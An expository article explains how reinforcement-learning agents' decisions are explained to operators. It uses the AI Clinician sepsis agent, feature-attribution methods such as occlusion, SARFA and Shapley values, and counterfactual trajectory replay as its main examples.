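# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents to Their Operators: Feature Attribution, Trajectory Replay and Dashboards

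## Reinforcement-learning agents, their operators and the purpose of explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from its own trials or from records of people's decisions which action to take in each situation. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and then faces the next situation. Training adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. The method suits work in which early decisions limit later ones, and researchers have built agents for drug dosing in intensive care, power grids, air traffic and process plants. Many of these agents run only in simulators or pilot projects. When an agent is used in real work, a person called the operator usually remains responsible for the running system, and either supervises the agent or decides whether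 to follow its advice.

A reinforcement-learning agent usually chooses its actions using a neural network, a large set of numerical weights from which even its developers cannot read the reasons for a choice. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Many of the methods produce post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training without changing the agent. Such an explanation is useful to an operator if it helps her predict what the agent will do, notice its faults, or follow its advice only when the advice is right.

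### States, actions and action values

The standard mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. A state is the information the agent uses to choose, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and latest blood tests. An action is one of the agent's options. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given action, and a reward function scores the outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Two patients with identical readings therefore count as the same case, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse, unless the designers include the trend in the state.

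A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards. Designers usually shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows its policy afterwards:

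Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Some agents learn a policy directly. Others learn a value for every action and can choose the action with the highest value without planning further, because the value already includes the future reward they expect. A choice that looks wrong over the next hour can therefore look right over the next three days, and an operator cannot tell from the value alone which later events it depends on.

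### How the AI Clinician picks a dose

A much-discussed example is a medical agent that suggests doses of two treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. The treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels and raise blood pressure, and doctors differ widely over how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the agent using the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital.

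The team cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described every step by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar condition, and each group became a state. The team divided doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no dose and four that each held a quarter of the doses doctors had given. The 25 combinations of these levels became the actions. The team then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the agent to treatments that doctors used fairly often. The agent received a reward only at the end of the record, +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

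An algorithm called policy iteration then computed the policy. It starts from a random policy, calculates the value of each state under that policy, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until no switch brings an improvement. The result is in effect a table of action values with 750 rows and 25 columns.

At the bedside, the software takes the latest four-hour summary of the patient and finds the state whose average patient is most similar. It then picks the combination with the largest value in that state's row and reports the median dose of the chosen band. In an invented example, the row holds 60 for a moderate vasopressor dose with little fluid, and 40 for plenty of fluid with no vasopressor. Ignoring the discount, 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) and 40 to a 70% chance, so the agent recommends the vasopressor. Both figures assume that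 every later dose will also follow the agent's policy, so they no longer apply if the doctor accepts this suggestion but then departs from the policy.

The AI Clinician was designed to give weight to distant outcomes. Its discount factor was 0.99, so an outcome 18 steps (three days) later loses only about a sixth of its weight. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) notes that doctors commonly give extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, although the excess may later harm organ function and survival. An agent rewarded only for survival can therefore withhold fluid while the monitor shows low blood pressure. This looks like a mistake to the nurse, who cannot tell from the monitor at that moment whether it is one. The AI Clinician uses a table that anyone can inspect, not a neural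 network, but pointing out that an action has the largest number in its row still does not explain the choice.

### The dispute over the estimated benefit

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the median value of the agent's policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own, on a second set of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. Nobody had treated those patients on the agent's advice, so the team used off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's value from records produced under another. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the agent would have. The team treated the agent as taking its preferred dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. If the other 24 dose combinations share that 1% evenly, a single disagreement cuts a patient's weight more than two-thousandfold compared with an agreement, other things being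 equal. Over a dozen steps or more, a small part of the cohort can largely determine the estimate.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors on the same measure in most of the 500 runs. They argued that the method rewards inaction on stable patients and barely tests the agent on difficult ones. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that their agent differs from that policy because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply shows that the agent has not merely learned to do nothing. But it also means that the measure can rank a clearly bad policy above the doctors because of which patients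 it counts, which makes any high score it produces less convincing.

The critics' rebuilt version of the agent is weaker evidence. They used data from 5,366 patients and one-hour time steps, and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their agent advised no treatment. As Komorowski and colleagues objected, this was a different model and a single hand-picked case.

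The critics have the stronger argument about step length. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover under treatment within four hours, and the summary then records a vasopressor given at normal pressure. The original team conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a trade-off with the available data. Sun and Tang (2026) later got the best overall results with steps of one and two hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

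Confounding is harder to correct. Doctors respond to signs that are never recorded, so a treatment can look harmful because they reserve it for patients who are already dying. Methods of this kind assume that no such hidden influence exists, but the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes this assumption as rarely true. Later audits cited in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) also question whether the estimated gains reflect a real benefit of treatment. The AI Clinician's advantage is therefore best read as a hypothesis to test in a clinical trial, and its operators cannot assume that the agent is usually right.

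### Operators and developers, advice and action

Developers choose the state variables, the reward and the length of a step. They have the training data and can retrain the agent if they dislike what they find. Operators must work with these choices. If an agent reacts too slowly to falling blood pressure, a developer can shorten the steps, but a doctor on a night shift can only decline the dose and has minutes to decide. An explanation that helps the developer debug the agent may therefore be of no use to the doctor.

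The agent's authority matters as much as the reader's role. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in two British hospital trusts in "shadow mode", in which the software computes recommendations that the doctors on duty do not see. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a follow-up study that runs the agent in real time on dedicated bedside computers. When an agent only advises, a person still makes every decision and needs the explanation before making it. An autonomous agent acts unless someone intervenes, so its operator has to spot any action worth stopping among many routine ones. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system was nowhere near ready to control doses directly.

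An agent that advises clinicians must sometimes depart from standard care if it is to improve on it. On the surface, a better recommendation and a dangerous error look the same, because both are doses the team would not have given. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Operators lose whatever the agent could add if they reject every surprising recommendation, but they are no longer supervising it if they accept them all.

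### Four things an operator might want to know

A doctor who sees the agent recommend a surprising dose may ask which inputs mattered for that decision, such as low blood pressure or a blood test from that morning. Komorowski and colleagues partly answered this question for their agent. They trained a second model to predict from the patient variables whether the agent would give a drug, ranked the variables by their importance to that prediction, and concluded that the agent relied on sensible clinical measurements. Jeter and colleagues objected that a ranking over all patients and all times doesn't explain any single dose. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the ranking as an overall comparison of the agent with doctors, but agreed that it does not make the decision for an individual patient interpretable.

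She may also want to know what would have happened under a different dose. The AI Clinician's transition probabilities can be used to estimate this by starting from the patient's state, forcing the other dose and simulating what follows. The estimate is only as accurate as the model. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million virtual patient courses under the doctors' policy, the predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The figures match closely, but they mainly reflect treatments doctors usually chose, so they do not test the model's predictions for treatments doctors seldom chose.

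The reward determines what the agent pursues. A doctor who knows that the agent is rewarded only for survival can predict that it will sometimes tolerate low blood pressure. Whether it should do so is disputed. Jeter and colleagues argued that without short-term rewards the agent cannot learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure, and Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials of different pressure targets had found no difference in mortality. Many agents have several aims, such as safety and cost, and the operator may need to know which one decided the agent's choice.

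Finally, an operator needs to know when the agent fails, preferably before it does. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and then assessed the AI Clinician against them. Good average scores are a poor guide to such failures. In the simulated trial reported in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, agents that had learned from fixed time steps adapted poorly to irregular ones, and the usual evaluation on past data did not reveal this.

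These questions call for different kinds of explanation. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. Questions about the influence of inputs concern a single action, while questions about what else could have happened concern a sequence. The agent's aims and failures mostly show in its whole policy, so an explanation of one dose will not cover them.

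### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards the agent, while reliance is behaviour, namely how far a person's decision follows the agent's advice. One can occur without the other. A tired doctor may accept a dose recommended by a system she distrusts, and another may think highly of the system but still write her own prescription. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in the agent, or reliance on it, matches how often the agent is right. The term also applies to people's confidence in their own judgement. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

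An operator who accepts recommendations as often as the agent is right can still accept the wrong ones. If an agent is right in 80 of 100 cases and an operator follows it in 80 cases picked at random, on average she accepts 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 right ones. To do better, she has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and an explanation can help her do that only if it looks different when the agent is wrong.

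More trust is therefore not a benefit in itself. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 physicians difficult cases with advice from a model that compares patients with similar past ones and is not a reinforcement-learning agent. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendation would have reduced this to 31.8%, below the 47.1% achieved without advice.

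Operators can also trust an agent too little or too much. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed recommendations regardless of quality, while novices over-relied on incorrect ones. They also cite studies in which explanations tended to raise trust even when it was unwarranted. A display that raises everyone's trust may help experts accept good recommendations, but it will also make novices more likely to follow bad ones.

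### What a dashboard contains

A dashboard gathers the material for such judgements on one screen. It typically shows the current state and how it has recently changed, the recommended action, and often the next-best alternatives with their action values or probabilities. Designers add explanations to these, including bars or heat maps for the influence of each input, a replay or forecast of what another action would lead to, a breakdown of the agent's aims, a few clips or cases that illustrate its general behaviour, and sometimes a warning that the present case is unlike the training data. Controls let the operator accept, change or reject the action. The AI Clinician Explorer, which Sivaraman and colleagues built in 2023, combines an interactive view of a patient's history with the AI Clinician's recommendations. Action values need careful interpretation because they are the agent's own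 estimates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reports that, on 44,894 real patient trajectories, values read directly from agents were overestimated by between 5 and 131 times.

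## How feature attribution is computed for an agent's decision

Feature attribution scores each of an agent's inputs by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Dashboards show these scores as bars and heat maps, and researchers call a heat map over an image a saliency map. There are several ways to compute the scores, and they can give different results for the same decision.

A small invented controller shows why. It opens or closes a tank's drain valve and has two inputs, the tank level and the inflow, each of which is either normal or high. The table gives its whole policy.

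| Tank level | Inflow | Probability of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.1 |
| High | Normal | 0.3 |
| Normal | High | 0.2 |
| High | High | 0.9 |

Both inputs are now high, the valve opens, and the operator wants to know which input was responsible.

### Gradient saliency

The cheapest method measures the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly. For input j in state s the score is

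g_j(s) = |∂π(s) / ∂s_j|

where π(s) is the output of the policy. Standard software computes the slopes for all inputs of a neural network in a single backward pass. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied this score to an agent that runs industrial air compressors, and averaged it over many states to rank the inputs. They combined it with two other methods, and concluded that system pressure and the demand forecast dominate the agent's decisions.

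A slope only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose the tank level were a continuous reading and the controller were almost certain to open the valve whenever it was above 80 centimetres. At 95 centimetres, another millimetre makes no difference, so the level's score is close to zero even though the high level is why the valve is open. The score also depends on the units. The slope for a pressure in pascals is 100,000 times smaller than for the same pressure in bar, so developers have to put the inputs on a common scale first.

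In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found that gradient maps worked poorly for agents that play video games from the screen image. They argued that changing the image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce one that could never occur in the game, so the map describes the agent's response to a physically meaningless image.

### Perturbation and occlusion

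A more direct method changes an input, runs the agent again and records how far the output moves. When the change removes the input's information altogether, the method is called occlusion. It needs a baseline, the value that stands in for the missing input, and the score is

score_j = f(s) − f(s with input j at its baseline)

where f is the output to explain. For the valve, "normal" is a natural baseline. Setting the level to normal lowers the probability of opening from 0.9 to 0.2, so the level scores 0.7. Setting the inflow to normal lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, so the inflow scores 0.6. Because the method only needs the agent's outputs, it works with any kind of agent, whereas gradients require access to the inside of the network. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list developers and experts as the audience for both methods.

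In an image a single pixel carries little information, so Greydanus and colleagues blurred small regions instead. If I is the image, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance, the altered image is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in a game of Pong, for instance, makes its position less certain. The saliency of the region is then

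S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u is the list of raw scores from which the network computes its action probabilities. The team repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 altered images for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and then enlarged the result to the size of the screen. Since the formula squares the differences and adds them up over all actions, a bright region may have counted for the chosen action, against it, or mainly affected other actions.

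Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because it is hard to remove information without adding any. A grey square hides what was behind it but also adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares several solutions, including solid patches, blurred circles and large sets of random masks. The same problem arises with numerical sensors. If a program sets a missing blood pressure to zero, the agent receives the reading of a patient whose heart has stopped, and the resulting bar reflects its response to that emergency.

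### SARFA: specific to the action and relevant to it

An input can affect how promising the whole situation is without affecting which action is best. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess move, using the program Stockfish as the agent. White moves a bishop to trap two black pieces, and the white queen plays no part in the trap. Removing the queen sharply lowers the value of every move, so methods that measure the drop in value mark it as important. One black pawn is also irrelevant, but removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, so methods that compare the whole policy before and after the removal mark the pawn as important.

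Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a separate correction for each case. It first turns the action values into shares that add up to one, using the softmax function. For the chosen action â,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

It then removes the input, which gives the altered state s′, and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

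If removing the queen lowers all values by the same amount, the shares stay as they were and Δp is zero. To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score combines both parts:

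K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either is low. If removing an input lowers the chosen action's share by 0.4 and leaves the other actions in the same proportions, K is 1 and the score is 0.57. If the removal also changes those proportions so that D is 3, K drops to 0.25 and the score to 0.31.

SARFA has limits that matter in a control room. If a valve can only open or stay shut, just one other action remains and its share is always 1, so D is always zero and the relevance test has no effect. The softmax is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the previous section's sepsis example, two doses had values of 60 and 40. If only these two are compared, the better dose has a share of practically 1. If removing an input narrows the gap from 20 points to 5, that input clearly mattered, but the share only falls to 0.993,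 and SARFA gives the input a score of about 0.01. With rewards of this size, the developer would need to rescale the agent's values first, and the scores would then depend on the chosen scale. The scores also run from 0 to 1, so they cannot show that an input counted against the action. Chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, but they were looking for a good move, whereas an operator has to judge whether the agent's move is good.

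### Shapley values

Occlusion attributed 0.7 to the level and 0.6 to the inflow, a total of 1.3, but the probability of opening rises by only 0.8 when both inputs go from normal to high. Shapley values always add up to the total change. They come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff among the players. In attribution, the inputs are the players and the agent's output is the payoff.

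The method adds the inputs one at a time, starting with none, and notes how much the output changes when each one joins. An input's contribution can depend on which others are already present, so the method averages over every possible order. Written as a formula, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs, C runs over all sets of inputs that do not contain i, |C| is the size of the set, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

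With two inputs, there are only two orders. Changing the level to high first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. Changing it second raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The average gain for the level is therefore 0.45. Changing the inflow adds 0.1 when it goes first and 0.6 when it goes second, an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

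The Shapley method differs from occlusion here because the inputs interact. Alone, a high level adds 0.2 and a high inflow adds 0.1. Together they add 0.8, so 0.5 of the change appears only when both are high. Occlusion credits each input with the full 0.5, because removing either one eliminates it, while the Shapley method credits each with half.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the conditions that justify this division. The scores must add up to the total change. Two inputs that always contribute equally must get equal scores, and an input that never changes anything must get zero. If two games are combined, their scores must combine in the same proportions. Shapley proved in 1953 that only his formula meets these conditions. The conditions define a fair division, but the proof doesn't show that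 the scores help a person predict the agent.

An operator could easily misread either set of numbers. If she takes the Shapley value of 0.45 to mean that the probability of opening will fall by 0.45 once the level returns to normal, she will expect a probability of 0.45, when it is actually 0.2. Occlusion gets this forecast right, but she may add its bars together and get a total of 1.3, which is more than any probability can fall. Neither chart shows that the controller responds mainly to the combination. A second controller with opening probabilities of 0.1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.9 in the same four situations would have exactly the same Shapley values, but it would open the valve 55% of the time on a high level alone, compared with 30% for the first. An operator who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell the two controllers apart and will mispredict at least one of them.

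The scores describe the controller's choice. They don't show what would keep the tank from overflowing or whether opening the valve was right, so she would also be wrong to read the longer bar as advice to attend to the tank's level before its inflow. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning.

### Action, prediction or result

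So far the output to explain has been the probability of an action. It could equally be the return that the agent predicts, or the return that it actually goes on to collect. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often mixed these up, and their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), treats them separately. All three versions use the Shapley formula and differ only in v(C):

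- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over all the states the agent visits in which the inputs in C have their present values.
- For prediction, v(C) is the average predicted return over those same states.
- For the outcome (performance, in other words), v(C) is the return the agent would really collect if it had to choose with only the inputs in C whenever it was in the present state, and could use all its inputs everywhere else.

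In one example, a driverless car follows road signs that each show a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right, although the road to the left is just as short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn would take the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 on arrival, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance get equal attribution scores throughout, because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart.

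| Score for direction and for distance | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return collected) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (return expected) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without the sign, the car would turn each way half the time, so at both junctions the sign raises the probability of the chosen turn by 0.5, and each part of the sign gets half of that increase. The choice at the first junction doesn't affect the journey, so the outcome scores there are zero. At the second, guessing would give an average return of 4 (half the time 9, half the time −1), and reading the sign raises it to 9. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the sign shows that the car is at the junction with a return of 8, which is below the average of 8.5 over the two junctions.

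A red bar next to "distance" at the first junction would therefore mean that the journey is longer than average. An operator could easily take it to mean that the distance counted against turning right, when it actually counted in favor.

This error occurs in practice because the value estimate is often the easiest number to explain. Beechey and colleagues list several studies that applied SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, to the agent's value function, and they use noughts and crosses to show how little this can explain a choice. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is the same everywhere and every square has a prediction score of zero. In the position they analyse, the agent must block a row or lose, and the outcome scores correctly identify the opponent's two marks in that row. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for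 Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also computes its scores from the part of the agent that estimates values, so they explain an estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the policy and the value estimate of the same agents, and found that the brightest regions were generally very different.

Attributing the value of the chosen action, Q(s, a), to the inputs only partly explains the choice, because an input that raises the value of every action by the same amount gets a large attribution without influencing the choice. For an operator who wants to know why the agent preferred one dose to another, attributing the difference between the two action values gives a better explanation. This is easy to compute because Shapley values are linear, so each input's Shapley value for the difference is its Shapley value for one action minus its Shapley value for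 the other.

Some programs explain the action's number instead of its probability, which causes a more basic error. Suppose action 1 closes a valve, 2 sounds an alarm and 3 opens the valve. When inputs are missing, the method averages the action number over possible states. If the agent would close the valve in half of them and open it in the other half, the average is 2, the alarm. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by using probabilities for discrete actions and averaging only continuous ones, such as the speed of a pump.

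Averaging behaviour scores over a month of operation does not show which inputs matter in general, even if the scores are computed correctly. Beechey and colleagues prove that under their definition each input's scores average to exactly zero, because they measure departures from the agent's average behaviour. A summary chart needs another quantity, such as the size of the scores regardless of sign, but then it no longer shows the direction of each input's effect.

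### Baselines and correlated sensors

All these calculations need the agent's output for a state that is partly unknown. *ReShap* (2026), a recent method in this family, is motivated by the problem that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, and that crude masking can produce states unlike any the agent encountered in training. The valve example avoided this problem by using "normal" as the baseline, which suits an operator who wants to know why the controller is behaving differently from how it does on a quiet day. Many plants have no such obvious reference state, in which case programs usually average over past data.

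There are two common ways to fill in the missing inputs. The marginal method draws values from all the data, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional method draws only from cases that match the known inputs. Both give the same result if the sensors are independent, but sensors in a real plant rarely are.

Suppose the tank's records show both inputs normal 80% of the time and both high 20% of the time. When neither input is known, both methods start from an average opening probability of 0.26 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so the change to divide is now 0.64. If only the high level is known, the marginal method fills in a normal inflow 80% of the time and arrives at 0.42. The conditional method fills in a high inflow every time, because the records never show a high level without one, and arrives at 0.9, so the same decision now has four explanations.

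| Method | Level | Inflow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline "normal" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Shapley, baseline "normal" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Shapley, marginal average | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Shapley, conditional average | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Both averages have drawbacks. The marginal method, like occlusion, uses the controller's output for a high level with normal inflow, a situation that has never occurred. A neural network will still produce an output for it, but training never corrected that output. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method for this reason.

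The conditional method, however, can credit an input that the agent ignores. For example, a controller might open with probability 0.9 when the level is high and 0.1 when it is normal, whatever the inflow. Since the two sensors always move together in the records, the inflow predicts the controller's decision as well as the level does, and the conditional method gives each input 0.32. The marginal method gives the level 0.64 and the inflow zero. If the inflow sensor fails, an operator needs to know whether the controller depends on it, and here the conditional bars would mislead her. Which method is better depends on what she wants to find out, so a dashboard needs to name the baseline for her to interpret its Shapley bars.

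### Computing cost

Computing gradients takes one pass through the network, and occlusion takes one extra run per input. An exact Shapley value requires v(C) for every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ sets. The valve has 4 sets, an agent with 21 inputs has about 2.1 million, and the AI Clinician, with 48 patient variables, has about 280 trillion. In SVERL, computing each v(C) also involves averaging over all the states the agent may visit.

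Programs commonly sample some of the orders at random and average over those. The result is an estimate with random error, and the work starts again for every new decision. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to do most of the work in advance. Their method, FastSVERL, trains two additional neural networks. The first receives a state with some inputs hidden, and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities by minimising the squared error

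( π(s, a) − π̂(s, a | C) )²

Many different states look the same once some inputs are hidden, so the network cannot get them all right. The error is smallest when it predicts their average, which is exactly the conditional average that SVERL needs. The second network learns to output the Shapley values themselves, by minimising

( v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in C} φ_i )²

over many randomly chosen sets C, where v(∅) is the output with nothing known. The program finally spreads any remaining discrepancy equally over the inputs, so that the scores add up. Once both networks are trained, a new decision takes a single pass, which is fast enough for a live display.

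Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical mistake of 0.1, as large as the gap between the valve's two Shapley values, so this result alone does not guarantee that the bars appear in the right order. They also ran versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, and training with 36 inputs took about as many steps as with 24. Nobody can compute the exact values for games of that size, so these runs show only that training stabilizes. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the second network may be explaining the first network's approximations instead of the agent.

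They also found a variant that needs less compute. It drops the first network and uses the agent's output in one randomly drawn matching state instead of the average. Individual training steps were noisier, but total training time halved in the small game and errors from the first network no longer carried over.

The explainer is less accurate when it has to learn from old records instead of fresh runs of the agent, and reweighting the records only partly corrects this. Explanations can also become outdated if the agent continues to learn. After large changes in the policy, errors rose sharply when the explainer got only one or two updates for each update of the agent, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty. An operator whose agent has just been retrained could therefore see explanations of the old policy. Continuous sensor readings are still an open problem, because stored experience covers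 the possible states too thinly to determine which ones match.

### An applied case: battery control in an office building

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate these choices by training agents to charge and discharge the battery of an office building with solar panels on a research campus in Karlsruhe. They used measurements from the summer of 2024. The agents had 21 inputs, including the battery's charge, solar output, electricity price, weather, and forecasts of price and demand for the next hour. The best agent, trained with the A2C algorithm, earned €568 more than the existing control on the test data.

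The team rejected SHAP, arguing that a policy depends on sequences of states and actions rather than on independent contributions of inputs, which makes the scores unstable. They report no test of this on their own agents, and the objection is too broad. A policy's choice in a given state is a function of that state's inputs, and SVERL defines Shapley values for it. The sequence matters when the return is the output to explain, and correlated inputs do cause problems, but both are reasons to choose v(C) carefully. Bezold and colleagues used SHAP on their compressor agent alongside gradients and hand-made test states, and judged the combined results physically plausible.

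Butt and colleagues first trained a decision tree to imitate each agent, rather than using SHAP. The best agent's tree first checks the battery's charge and discharges the battery if it is above 90%. Otherwise, its decision depends on battery power, the current price, the price forecast and humidity. The tree is easy to read, but it earned only €29 when it controlled the battery, about a twentieth of the agent's profit, so it leaves out most of what makes the agent profitable.

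They then removed one input at a time, trained a new agent without it, and compared the profits. The table shows some of the results for A2C and for a second algorithm, PPO.

| Input removed before training | A2C profit (€) | PPO profit (€) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery charge | −294 | −368 |
| Electricity price | 31 | 310 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |

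The result for battery charge makes sense, because an agent cannot plan without the battery's charge level. Other results are harder to believe. Humidity appears to help A2C as much as the electricity price does, while PPO does better without either. Butt and colleagues explain the result for current demand by arguing that demand has to be met in any case, so only its forecast helps the agent prepare. That is possible, but the table gives a single figure for each combination, with no range over repeated training runs. Results from this kind of training vary between runs, and a loss of €9,237 looks more like a failed run than a measure of a forecast's value.

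Retraining without an input is also flawed in principle because it produces a different agent. The comparison therefore measures how useful the input is for learning rather than how much the original agent relied on it. Beechey and colleagues considered defining v(C) by retraining and decided against it partly for this reason. In the tank example, level and inflow always rise together, so a controller retrained without the inflow sensor could do just as well, and the sensor would then score zero. But the controller now in use relies on that sensor, and would open the valve only 30% of the time if the sensor wrongly read normal during a high inflow.

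Butt and colleagues suggest that their explanations could help a layperson who works with the battery, and conclude that the approach increases trust in the learned policies. They tested neither claim, and state that evaluation with human subjects was beyond the scope of their work. They judged the explanations by domain knowledge and by how transparent their structure was. No building operator used the trees or the removal scores to predict what the agent would do or to decide when to overrule it.

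## How replayed trajectories, reward breakdowns and policy summaries work

Feature attribution shows an operator which inputs led the agent to open a valve, but not what would happen to the tank if the valve stayed shut. Other dashboard tools show consequences through replays of alternative actions, breakdowns of the expected return by goal, and policy summaries. Policy summaries use a few episodes to illustrate the agent's general behaviour. All these tools rely on forecasts from either a simulator or the agent's own value estimates, so even a clear display can be wrong about what will happen.

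### Replaying a decision with a different action

To replay a decision, a program needs a simulator, or a model learned from past data, that can start from a stored state. It then takes these steps:

1. Restore the state in which the agent made the decision.
2. Force a different action.
3. Run the simulator forward for a fixed number of steps while a stated policy, usually the agent's own, chooses the later actions.
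4. Repeat the run many times if outcomes are partly random.
5. Do the same with the action the agent really chose, and compare the results.

Researchers call the alternative run a counterfactual trajectory. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a program that computes one for every state an agent passes through. In the paper, the agent drives a simulated car on a busy highway. At each step, COViz forces the agent's second-best action, lets it drive on for a total of seven steps, stores the result, reloads the original state and continues with the preferred action. In the video, a red rectangle showing the alternative run starts at the car and moves away as the two courses diverge. The program does all this in advance, so the viewer doesn't have to wait.

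Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action because they consider it the most likely alternative, but the program could also accept one the user selects. This option matters more to an operator, who usually has her own alternative in mind, such as the dose she would have prescribed.

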